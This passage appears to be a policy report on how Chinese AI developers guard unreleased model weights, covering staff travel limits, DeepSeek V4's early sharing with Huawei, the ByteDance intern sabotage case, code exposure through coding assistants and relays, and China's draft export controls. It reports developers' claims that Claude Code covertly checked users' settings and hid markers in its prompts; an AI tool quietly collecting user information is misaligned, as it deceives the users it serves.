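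Accidental disclosure is harder to judge, because an engineer who says too much to a stranger at a conference may also learn something useful there. Reporting and debriefing seem better suited to this problem than refusing permission to travel. If several travellers describe approaches by the same recruiter, officials can warn others before they leave. But this depends on travellers being honest, and an engineer who had accepted money from a foreign company would have good reason not to report the meeting.

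Travel limits may also discourage theft by keeping thieves within reach of Chinese courts. An employee who sells a checkpoint to a foreign company risks a long prison sentence, but this threat is weaker if they can leave China before anyone notices the copying. Employees who must wait weeks for permission to travel have less chance of escaping. The effect is hard to measure because there is no record of thefts that employees decided not to attempt.

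### Which leaks they leave untouched

Taking away an employee's passport would not stop them from sending an unreleased Moonshot model abroad from Beijing. To prevent this, Moonshot would have to limit who can read the model files and monitor its network for large uploads.

The restrictions also do not protect against intruders who have no contact with employees. In January 2025, Wiz's researchers accessed an exposed DeepSeek database over the internet, and the location of DeepSeek's staff had no bearing on the exposure or the access. An attacker with an engineer's stolen login could also get in remotely. If DeepSeek collected passports in response to the attention it received that winter, it addressed a different risk from the one Wiz had found.

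An engineer in Hangzhou can also explain a training method on an encrypted call, or join another Chinese company. Such a move should worry DeepSeek more than it worries the government, because if a DeepSeek researcher joins Alibaba, the knowledge stays in China but goes to a competitor.

Some of the developers' most valuable files may already be on the machines of the offshore partners they use for training. Travel restrictions on the developers' own engineers do not protect those copies.

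The choice of people is also odd if the goal is to protect files. Bloomberg's sources describe a list of founders, executives and important researchers. A junior engineer who maintains the storage system might have access to more checkpoints than a famous founder, but seem too unimportant to be listed.

### Recruitment, morale and the aim of keeping talent

Bloomberg warned that the approval rule could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and retain staff. Ambitious engineers may go abroad before officials consider them important enough to restrict. Tom's Hardware adds that Chinese researchers who already work overseas may hesitate to return. Both effects would take years to appear, and the evidence so far is mostly predictions. The family rule could make recruitment and retention even harder, because a promotion might limit where an engineer's children can travel.

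People who are not on the list may lose the most. According to Li, a scholar at Singapore's RSIS, founders and elite researchers can probably still cross borders thanks to their money and contacts, but students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs may find it harder. Li was describing the combined effect of travel scrutiny, visa limits and export controls in China and the United States. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li as saying that "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning knowledge that people pass on by working together and seldom write down.

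Chinese developers want to protect their own unpublished knowledge, but they also need to learn from researchers abroad. An engineer who can't visit foreign colleagues can still read their papers, but will miss much of what they say about failed experiments. A company with fewer advanced chips than its American rivals can less easily spare the computing time to repeat those failures.

Poor morale can weaken security. Employees who feel distrusted may be less willing to report mistakes, follow tedious procedures and refuse bribes, and those who want to leave but cannot may be easier for a foreign agency to recruit. No report has linked a leak at a Chinese AI company to resentment over travel restrictions.

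Some experts think the real purpose is to keep talented people in China. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that China had done well in attracting AI talent back but that "these might be one way journeys". He did not find the restrictions surprising, given the salaries American companies offer. Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University suggested that China might be trying to consolidate and protect its existing abilities and advance faster.

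The evidence supports both aims, protecting secrets and retaining talent. The debriefings of 2025 are best explained by secrecy, because officials who only wanted people to come home would not need to know whom they had met. The approval list fits retention better, because officials reportedly select people by their importance rather than their access to particular files. The rule on families also fits retention better, since a spouse on a short holiday is unlikely to reveal how DeepSeek trains its models, but an executive whose family is already abroad has one less reason to return.

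## Unreleased models in the hands of staff, partners and outside tools

Before the public can download a model, employees test it, chipmakers adapt their software to it, and engineers may paste parts of its code into another company's AI assistant. DeepSeek's V4 is a useful example because reporters covered it for more than three months before its release, though they relied mostly on unnamed sources.

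### DeepSeek V4 before its release

On 9 January 2026 The Information reported that DeepSeek would launch V4 in the coming weeks, citing two people with direct knowledge of the plan. It also mentioned early tests by DeepSeek's employees.

On 25 February, Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers several weeks to prepare their software for V4, but had not shown the model to Nvidia or AMD (*DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond.

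In early April The Information reported that DeepSeek had spent months working with Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. The chip companies helped rewrite parts of the model's code and test it, according to two people close to DeepSeek cited in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips to prepare for the launch. So at least one of DeepSeek's direct competitors, Alibaba, seems to have known something about its plans, though nobody reported that Alibaba had the model.

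DeepSeek posted preview versions of V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash on Hugging Face on 24 April. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Huawei announced "full support" for DeepSeek's models the same day. A chipmaker could hardly have supported such a large new model that quickly without earlier access, and Quartz (2026) reports that Huawei said it had coordinated closely with DeepSeek. Huawei's early access is therefore well supported, but the evidence on Cambricon, Nvidia and AMD is weaker.

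If Huawei already had V4 on 25 February and kept it, its engineers worked with some version of the model for at least 58 days before the public could download it. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only twelve days after customers could first use the model.

### Why chipmakers get models early

A model needs kernels, small programs that carry out its calculations on a chip. A new kind of model may run slowly, or not at all, until engineers write new kernels for it.

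V4 was different enough from its predecessors to need such work. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two new forms of attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to what came before. When working with a million tokens (short pieces of text), V4-Pro uses 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 used. A chip without suitable kernels would lose much of that saving.

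Early access to a model lets a chipmaker have its kernels ready on launch day, so the developer's customers can run the model cheaply from the start. Reuters describes sharing pre-release versions with Nvidia and AMD as standard practice. DeepSeek had done so before, and the chairman of a US House committee on China said Nvidia gave the company extensive technical help with V3, according to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*.

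Reuters could not determine why DeepSeek left the American companies out this time. Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies thought this was probably part of a Chinese government strategy to disadvantage American hardware. He expected little effect on Nvidia and AMD, because most businesses don't run DeepSeek's models and AI coding tools have cut tuning time from months to weeks. If he is right about the tools, developers could protect their models better by giving them to chipmakers later.

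DeepSeek may have had something to hide from Nvidia in particular. A Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in mainland China on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules ban from being exported there, and might try to remove technical signs of this. Nvidia's engineers would be well placed to spot such signs. But Reuters could not learn how the official knew, and a wish to promote Chinese chips would explain the decision equally well.

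### What a partner may hold

It is unclear what Huawei actually received, because "early access" can mean very different things:

| Form of access | What the partner gets | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Answers to its own prompts | The model's abilities, and answers that a rival could use as training data |
| Code with random weights | The model's design and the software that runs it | The design, but none of the trained abilities |
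| Real weights on the developer's machines | Supervised use of the full model | Whatever the partner's engineers can copy or remember |
| Real weights on the partner's machines | Its own copy of the model | The whole model, if the partner's security fails |

A chipmaker can do much of its work with random weights, because how fast a chip multiplies two grids of numbers depends mainly on the size of the grids. But V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and its trained weights largely determine which ones. Random weights would therefore spread the work across the chips differently than the trained weights do. Engineers also need the real weights to check that the model still answers correctly on a chip that rounds numbers differently.

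Huawei and Cambricon probably had more than access to a hosted model, since their engineers reportedly helped to rewrite the code. They may well have tested the real weights too, but they could have done so on Huawei chips in DeepSeek's own data centre, in which case the files need not have left it. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* says Western chipmakers typically receive the weights of new models early, but this doesn't show what DeepSeek gave Huawei.

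The distinction matters because a copy of V4-Pro fits on a portable drive. DeepSeek stores most of the model's parameters in four bits each, so the model takes up somewhat more than 800 gigabytes.

DeepSeek's choice of Chinese partners made it easier to protect V4 through Chinese courts and trade-secret law. But if Huawei held the weights, a thief could steal them by breaking into either company. The industry pledge that both companies have signed doesn't cover weights.

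### Real leaks, doubtful leaks and a fake

Many supposed leaks appeared during the long wait for V4. The most credible were internal claims that people passed to reporters. The claims about Huawei's chips proved correct. Either the January sources were wrong about the launch date or DeepSeek changed its plans, since V4 appeared 15 weeks later.

Employees or partners were evidently discussing an unreleased product with journalists. Some may have had permission, since companies sometimes brief reporters anonymously to attract attention. But someone who knew only the launch date could have traded on it. Gordon reported that on the day V4 was released, shares in two of DeepSeek's competitors fell by more than 9%, while shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI processors, rose 10% in Hong Kong.

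In February, supposed test outputs appeared online. Kilo's *DeepSeek V4*, a blog post from a company that sells coding tools, reports that they included a drawing of an Xbox controller in 54 lines of SVG, a text-based image format. People attributed the drawing to a "V4 Lite", but DeepSeek did not use that name in April. The drawing could have come from V4-Flash under a working title or from another company's model. If it was genuine, somebody outside DeepSeek had probably seen the model's answers, which requires much less access than holding the weights.

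A widely shared screenshot showed V4 scoring 83.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, which would have put it ahead of the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the time. AI Insight Log reported in *DeepSeek V4 Benchmark Leak Fuels Talk of a New Coding King* that the figures were fabricated, but the site is a weak source and wrongly expected V4 in mid-February. If the score was made up, it is not evidence of a leak at DeepSeek.

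There appears to be no public report that V4's weights leaked before 24 April. Thirteen days before the release, Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 Expected to Launch in Late April with Massive Parameter Scale* (2026) still reported a rumoured size of roughly 1 trillion parameters, with 32 to 37 billion in use at a time. Both figures were well below V4-Pro's actual ones. Anyone with the files could have counted the parameters in minutes, so the weights were probably not circulating widely.

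This is evidence against a public leak, but not against a secret theft. Claims on small Chinese forums might also never reach the international press, and V4 might have leaked shortly before release without anyone noticing.

### Other developers' models

The reporting on V4 doesn't cover how Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai handle their unreleased models. If sharing models early with chipmakers is as standard as Reuters says, these companies probably do it too, but that isn't evidence of a leak at any of them.

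The closest Chinese case with a court finding concerns Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app in China. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled that a rival had unlawfully put the architecture and parameters of a Douyin model into its own camera app, according to MLex's *ByteDance's Douyin wins appeal to safeguard its AI model via competition law* (2025). The model, which turned photographs into comic-style pictures, was probably already in public use, so the case provides little evidence about security before release.

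The court found that a competitor had copied a model's parameters, though not necessarily by breaking into a server. This qualifies the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s statement that there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. China's Supreme People's Court has also included a case on model weights in its 2025 list of typical unfair-competition cases, which it publishes to help courts apply the law consistently (National Law Review, *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, 2025). A developer whose weights turn up in a competitor's product in China therefore has a realistic chance in court.

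### The ByteDance intern

The clearest reported insider case at a Chinese AI developer is an alleged act of sabotage at ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the Doubao chatbot. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company says a doctoral student interning on its commercialisation technology team tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August.

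The public learned of it in October, when a message spread through WeChat groups. According to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), the message claimed that an intern had inserted destructive code that affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with a research project but called the figures seriously exaggerated. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said the interference had not affected commercial projects or its large models.

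ByteDance then sued him in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. Chen reported in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that the former intern had repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigations. No ruling appears to be public, so the accusation still rests on ByteDance's account.

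ByteDance's account changed somewhat between October and November. At first the company stressed how little harm the intern had done, but in its later disciplinary notice, which Chen describes, it said he had caused a significant waste of resources. Both statements can be true if the research project bore all the losses. The target of the attack is also in some doubt. Mo and Goh (2024) wrote that ByteDance accused him of attacking the infrastructure for training its large language model, which is hard to reconcile with the company's statement.

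If ByteDance's account is right, an intern was able to alter code that a training run depended on, and may have done so for weeks before anyone stopped him. Someone with that access could probably also have copied the project's checkpoints, because training code has to save and load them. Copying would be harder to notice, since engineers investigate when a training run goes wrong, but copying a checkpoint doesn't change it.

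The most useful defences are ordinary, such as having a second engineer review each change to the code and giving interns accounts that reach only their own project.

### How code leaves through AI tools

Employees can also expose a company's secrets by accident when they use an AI coding assistant. The assistant runs on the engineer's computer, but its model usually runs on the vendor's servers. When an engineer asks for help with a bug, the assistant sends the vendor the contents of the relevant files along with the question. It may also send error messages, folder names and any access key that someone left in the code. At an open-weight developer, the files could include training code that the company intends to keep private.

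Anthropic and OpenAI do not officially support users in mainland China, so many Chinese engineers reach the two companies' models through relay services, which are separate companies that forward customers' requests. A relay can normally read everything it forwards.

In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned about these relay services. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post article, reports that the ministry accused some relays of keeping users' data without adequate encryption, so that it could leak or be sold. The ministry said others contained backdoors, hidden ways past security controls, that could let someone steal accounts and monitor engineers' devices. It also warned that a relay might commit fraud by secretly replacing an expensive model with a cheaper one.

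The article names no offending relay and no company that lost code, so the warning is poor evidence of how often this happens. The technical danger is still real, because an engineer who buys cheap access from an unknown seller cannot check what the seller stores.

Chinese AI developers can simply let their engineers use the company's own model on its own servers instead, but Chinese models are not as good as American ones. When the ministry issued its warning, American models held the top six places in Artificial Analysis' coding index. The gap may be smaller now, since Moonshot's K3.1 Pro has overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the firm's general index.

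### Alibaba's ban on Anthropic's tools

From 10 July 2026, Alibaba barred its employees from using Anthropic's AI tools at work. An insider told Caixin that the company had put Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, on its list of high-risk software (*Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns*, 2026). Staff had to uninstall Anthropic's products and switch to Qoder, Alibaba's own assistant. Reuters also reported the ban, citing one unnamed person, in a story carried by AsiaOne (*Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says*, 2026).

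The South China Morning Post quoted Alibaba as citing security vulnerabilities and back-door risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor*. Alibaba owns the newspaper, so the quotation is probably accurate, but the coverage is less independent.

Alibaba had reason for concern because developers had said days earlier that Claude Code inspected the time zone and proxy settings on a user's computer and hid markers in the prompts it sent to Anthropic. According to a Reddit post quoted in Outlook Business' *Alibaba Bans Claude Code After Anthropic's 'Theft' Allegations*, the markers showed whether someone using a proxy was in China or connected to a Chinese AI laboratory. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic replied that this was an experiment from March, meant to stop unauthorised resellers and prevent distillation, in which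 a company trains its model on another model's answers. He said the next day's release would remove it.

"Back door" seems too strong a term for what the developers described. The hidden code sent information about users, but the developers didn't allege that it let Anthropic take files or control a computer. Alibaba's worry is still reasonable, because a coding assistant needs permission to read files and run commands, and a vendor that had hidden one function could hide another.

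Concern about leaking code can't fully explain the ban, though. In March, Alibaba was planning to reimburse employees who bought outside AI development tools, according to GMT8 Press' *Alibaba is currently pushing forward with an internal plan* (2026). Code sent to an outside vendor left the company in March just as it did in July. The reports of the ban also mention only Anthropic's products, although other foreign assistants would carry much the same risk.

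The dispute between Anthropic and Alibaba is probably part of the reason. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude through more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Alibaba may have wanted to retaliate. It also had a practical reason to stop sending prompts to Anthropic, which could study them to learn what Alibaba's engineers were working on.

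Legal caution may have contributed to Alibaba's ban on Claude Code. Anthropic already prohibited Chinese companies and the foreign businesses they own from using its models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026). People Matters' *Alibaba tells employees to stop using Claude Code* cites a Reuters source who said that companies worry more than individuals about breaking such rules. The ban also gives Qoder many new users inside Alibaba, and TechRadar's *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* suggests that this could be one of the ban's aims.

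Chinese officials had already encouraged caution about AI tools at other organizations. In March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, warned staff against installing OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a user's computer, according to unnamed people quoted by Taipei Times (2026). Some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company network, while others only needed prior approval. Nobody has reported that officials told Alibaba to ban Claude Code.

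The switch to Qoder keeps Alibaba's code on Alibaba's systems, but engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot who used it would be sending their code to a competitor. Alibaba also cannot fully enforce the ban by removing software from office computers, because individual developers in China already reach Claude by routing their traffic through servers in the United States. It would also have to keep its source code off employees' personal laptops.

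## The move to control exports of model weights in 2026

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had been meeting leading AI companies to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. Three people familiar with the talks said that officials from the state planning agency took part and that the companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to 世界新聞網's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流*, a Chinese-language summary. The limits could cover closed models, some open-weight models and unreleased models. Officials had not decided whether to adopt the limits and might apply them only to future models.

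Officials also discussed treating the leak or theft of core AI technology as an offence under national-security law, perhaps a criminal one. Unlike a trade-secret case, a prosecution might not depend on whether the developer had tried to keep the checkpoint confidential. It is unclear whether officials meant to punish only the thief or also a company whose carelessness let the thief in. Punishing the company would give it a stronger reason to protect its checkpoints, but also a reason to keep quiet about a theft.

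Two weeks later the Financial Times reported on the discussions, citing two participants. 聯合新聞網's *中國也打算緊縮AI與晶片技術出口管制 限制海外下載「模型權重」*, a Taiwanese summary of that report, states that the ministry was considering limits on sending key training data abroad and on foreign downloads of model weights. Foreign customers could still use the models through the cloud. The ministry might put these measures in the next edition of its export catalogue, which lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Some companies objected that the stricter options would slow Chinese AI down.

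張 writes in *中美角力｜憂技術外洩 內地擬收緊外國訪問國產AI模型權限* that the Wall Street Journal described a stricter government review of models before launch. The existing review focuses on safety and misuse. Under the stricter review, officials could delay the release of models containing sensitive technology, or restrict their use by certain groups, such as foreign entities.

These reports seem to conflict with what laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues in Shanghai the same month, that the government was not pressing them to close their models, although limiting some foreign downloads is a smaller step than closing a model. The October draft is consistent with both accounts, because it would place unreleased weights under export control but still let companies publish them.

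### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the export catalogue. The public could comment on the proposal until 15 November, according to IT之家's text of the announcement. From the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies with the Commerce Ministry beforehand.

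The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) advises companies in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* that a technology's appearance in the draft does not yet mean they need a licence to export it, though the existing catalogue or other laws may already restrict it. But companies must register the export now, even if the export began before 16 October and is still under way.

Of the 23 AI entries, six would ban exports and 17 would require a licence. The bans would apply to technologies including AI that writes malicious code and changes it to escape detection, if it meets certain benchmarks and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Tools that use AI to find software flaws would need a licence if they met a set standard. Moonshot's unfiltered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro might therefore fall under one of these entries as well as the general one for large models.

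The Commerce Ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. IT之家 (2026) reprinted the ministry's questions and answers in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*. The Straits Times reported that Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg the revision was "more than routine maintenance". The ministry has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, but ChinaTalk found no earlier revision that also introduced temporary registration.

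### Which large models the draft covers

Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model if the model took at least 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or has ability at a "global leading level". The draft defines that level as a place in the world's top ten.

The compute test probably covers no Chinese model yet. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the same threshold, as does California's law on advanced models.

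Chinese developers stay below it partly because of how they design their models. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters in use for each token, times the number of tokens in training. Many Chinese models use only a small fraction of their parameters at once. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion, so the number of training tokens it would need to reach the threshold is:

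10^26 ÷ (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 340 trillion

A model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, would still need about 160 trillion training tokens. Developers that disclose the size of their training sets usually report tens of trillions.

The parameter test has more effect. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters as of 20 October: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. DeepSeek and Z.ai had none, but their next models could well exceed that size. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times. A developer could avoid the test by building a model just under the limit.

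The top-ten test is the hardest to predict. It relies on public rankings by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, but doesn't name any. The rankings may measure overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. ChinaTalk points out that a place in the top ten on one of these might be enough. A cheap, popular model could qualify on usage alone, and a developer could bring its model under export control by improving the model's safety score.

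The test applies at the time of export, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), so whether a model needs a licence can also change. A private checkpoint that needed one in October might not need one in March if enough better models had appeared since.

If a model meets any of the three tests, the draft covers its weights, key checkpoints, underlying source code and architecture, and the methods its developer uses to optimise training and speed up the finished model. These are most of the technical assets an open-weight developer keeps private. A company could therefore need a licence to send training software to a foreign partner, even if it sent no weights. The draft does not list user records or access keys.

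### How "important data" enters the test

News reports differ on whether a model must also have been trained on important data, the category of data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or the public. In Bloomberg's report, as carried by The Straits Times, the controls would cover a model if it was trained on important data and either had 2 trillion parameters or ranked in the top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists models trained on important data and models that meet the technical thresholds as separate groups.

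Jincheng Tongda & Neal, who worked from the draft's annex, confirm that training on important data is a separate ground for control. The draft would require a licence to export a model of any size that provides services after training on important data. It would ban the export of models trained on core data, the highest grade of data.

The difference would change the outcome in many cases. Suppose a hospital software company trains a 7-billion-parameter model on patient records that a ministry has listed as important data. The company would need a licence to send the model abroad, even though the model is far too small to meet the parameter test. Moonshot would need a licence to export a model the size of Kimi K3, even if it had trained the model only on public web pages. On Bloomberg's reading, neither company would need a licence.

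The Data Security Law has no rule on whether a model gets the same grade as its training data. The draft would also partly fill this gap by giving models their own status for exports. A developer that trained a model on patient records could need permission to export the weights, even if it kept all the records in China.

This ground for control has two exclusions. One is for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain in public. The other is for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, if the model has not materially improved research on core technology in that field, the developer has taken "necessary security measures", and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. If officials count the 0.1% in tokens, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens could include 30 billion tokens of important data and stay within the limit. A model that qualifies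 would still need a licence if it met one of the three technical tests.

### What developers could still do freely

The ministry would not control AI technology that is already public through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes. This exemption applies to all the AI entries, including the banned technologies, according to Akin.

Foreign customers could also go on using controlled models online. The ministry said the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. A customer who sends prompts to a model through an API, app or website receives only answers, so the developer would need no licence for the model. The ministry also excludes lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that it has not defined these in detail. A company couldn't safely assume that calling a model "lightweight" would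 exempt it.

Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, even if the developer kept full ownership and control of the model. The developer could get an automatic licence if the servers belonged to its own cloud.

The first open-source release of a restricted model would also get an automatic licence. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that companies could make such exports once they had registered them. Automatic licences would also cover data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards.

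The ordinary procedure for restricted technology is slower. *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025), a legal guide published on Mondaq, explains that a company must apply to the provincial commerce department before signing a contract. The department checks the application with the science authorities and, if satisfied, issues a letter of intent. The company can then sign the contract and apply for the licence. An open-source release has no contract and no particular buyer, so it would fit this procedure badly. Akin notes that the ministry has not published all the details of its simpler procedure.

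### How the draft differs from the July plans

The draft is milder than the July reports suggested, at least for open-weight developers:

| Idea reported in July | October draft |
|---|---|
| Limit foreign downloads of weights | Automatic licence for open-source releases, and no control once the weights are public |
| Let foreigners keep using models through the cloud | Online access stays outside the controls |
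| Limit transfers of key training data | Controls on models trained on important or core data |
| Limit the manufacture of Chinese-designed chips abroad | Automatic licence for having chips made abroad |
| Limit foreign takeovers of AI companies | Registration when a foreign party gains ownership or control of listed technology |
| Review models more strictly before release | No equivalent |
| Make leaking core AI technology an offence | No equivalent |

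Companies' objections may have had some effect. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* relays a post from a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, in which two lawyers at the Dacheng firm compared the October text with a draft from a few months earlier. They said that the ministries had adjusted some of the AI entries to follow developments in the industry and had adopted several of the companies' suggestions. The account was defending the policy and had a reason to portray the ministries as responsive, but the changes since July also suggest that they were.

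The draft does not include a leak offence, but officials may not have dropped the idea. Two ministries cannot create a crime by revising a catalogue. In China that takes legislation, which would probably come separately and later.

### The registration duty

According to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a company must register when it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, when it authorises someone abroad to use it, when a foreign party becomes the technology's owner or controller, and in any other case the Commerce Ministry specifies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give a licence to use model weights as an example of authorising use. ChinaTalk sees the rule on foreign owners and controllers as a response to Meta's attempt to buy Manus.

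On the form, the company states who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. ChinaTalk adds that the form has fields for the technology's secrecy grade and for details of exports made without a contract, the second of which may be meant for open-source releases. The company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies reported to have registered. Late on 22 October, the state-linked account posted that they had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorising overseas use. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) called this approval, but the passage it quotes mentions only completed procedures. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that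 the post named no model versions, destination countries or authorisation documents.

DeepSeek's registration is a little surprising, because none of its published models reaches 2 trillion parameters or, by Epoch AI's estimates, 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek may have expected a model to meet the top-ten test, registered a larger model that it had not announced, or registered as a precaution.

MiniMax was more specific, telling the market that it had registered "some recently released and upcoming models", according to Reuters' account in Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The Commerce Ministry therefore learned something about MiniMax's plans before the public did. The form reportedly contains commercial and technical descriptions, and nobody has reported that companies must submit the weights.

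### V4-Pro and Kimi K3 before and after publication

If the draft had been in force from the start of 2026, it would have preceded two releases. DeepSeek was preparing V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, at the start of the year and published its weights on 24 April. Moonshot published Kimi K3, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, on 27 July.

Before publication, V4-Pro would have been below the compute and parameter thresholds. The top-ten test would have been awkward to apply because outsiders could not yet test and rank the model. DeepSeek could probably have sent the weights to a foreign company without a licence, unless it had trained the model on important data or the model fell under another AI entry, such as those for agents. Kimi K3 would have needed a licence because of its size alone.

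| What the developer does | V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends unreleased weights to a foreign company | Probably no licence | Ordinary licence |
| Puts unreleased weights on its own cloud abroad | Probably no licence | Automatic licence |
| Offers the model to foreigners through an API in China | No licence | No licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Probably no licence | Automatic licence |
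| Sends the published weights abroad | No licence | No licence |
| Sends private checkpoints abroad after publication | Probably no licence | Ordinary licence |

Whether a model needs a licence could depend on when its developer publishes the weights. When a developer opens an API first, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, testing firms can rank the model while its weights are still private. A smaller model released this way might enter a top ten and need a licence before its weights went online. If the developer published the weights on launch day, as DeepSeek did with V3.2 in December 2025, the model would have no independent ranking when it was exported. The ministries could address this by accepting a developer's own test results, but the definition refers to public evaluations.

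Moonshot released K3.1 Pro under the temporary rules. It opened the API on 23 October, a week after registration became compulsory, and published the weights on 4 November. Because the model has about 2.8 trillion parameters, Moonshot would have had to register the release of the weights, but not the API. Under the full catalogue, an employee who sent the weights to a foreign laboratory without a licence on 3 November would have broken the rules, but by 5 November the weights were public and the employee could have sent them to anyone.

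The draft protects Moonshot's control over when and how the model leaves China. Moonshot loses that control once anyone can download the weights, even though the model remains just as capable. The export restriction would therefore have lasted only until release for weights that Moonshot planned to publish, but it could last for years for the unfiltered version, which Moonshot may never publish.

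The draft would also make it easier for Chinese developers to prepare a large model for Chinese chips than for American ones. Before V4's release, DeepSeek reportedly worked with Huawei and left out Nvidia. If the draft had been in force and the model had exceeded 2 trillion parameters, DeepSeek could have given the weights to Huawei's engineers in China without exporting them, but it would have needed a licence to send them to Nvidia in California. A private test by a chipmaker is not clearly among the cases that qualify for an automatic licence.

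### Why companies might hurry

ChinaTalk argues that companies have an incentive to release large models before the final rule arrives, since the exclusion for public technology would then cover them. A developer with a finished 3-trillion-parameter model could publish it now, after registering, rather than risk being refused a licence later.

The promised automatic licence weakens this incentive, because a company that can publish next year by filling in a form gains little by publishing early. But the company has to trust that the licence will really be automatic, and the ministries can still change the draft. Companies with models close to one of the banned entries have more reason to worry, because the automatic licence applies only to restricted technology.

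Publishing earlier reduces the time a developer must guard the final weights, but it also leaves less time to test the model for dangerous abilities and to check that the release doesn't accidentally include a private key or an internal file.

### Whether export control makes weights safer

To comply with the draft, a company would need its lawyers and engineers to determine which models meet its criteria, which checkpoints and programs count as core technology, and which foreign subsidiaries or suppliers can access them. Good security starts with much the same inventory. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies to bring lawyers, researchers, product managers and overseas teams together during product design, because how they deploy a model will determine which rules apply.

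The rules for servers abroad could have the most practical effect. A developer would need an ordinary licence to put a restricted model on a foreign company's machines, but would qualify for an automatic one if it used its own cloud. This would give developers a reason to keep private weights on machines they control, where fewer outsiders could copy them.

The rules would also cover transfers within a corporate group. The Mondaq guide says that existing law does not exempt these transfers, and that a Chinese company may well be exporting technology when staff at its foreign affiliate look it up and use it. A developer that let its Singapore office browse a folder of checkpoints would therefore have a legal reason to restrict access to it.

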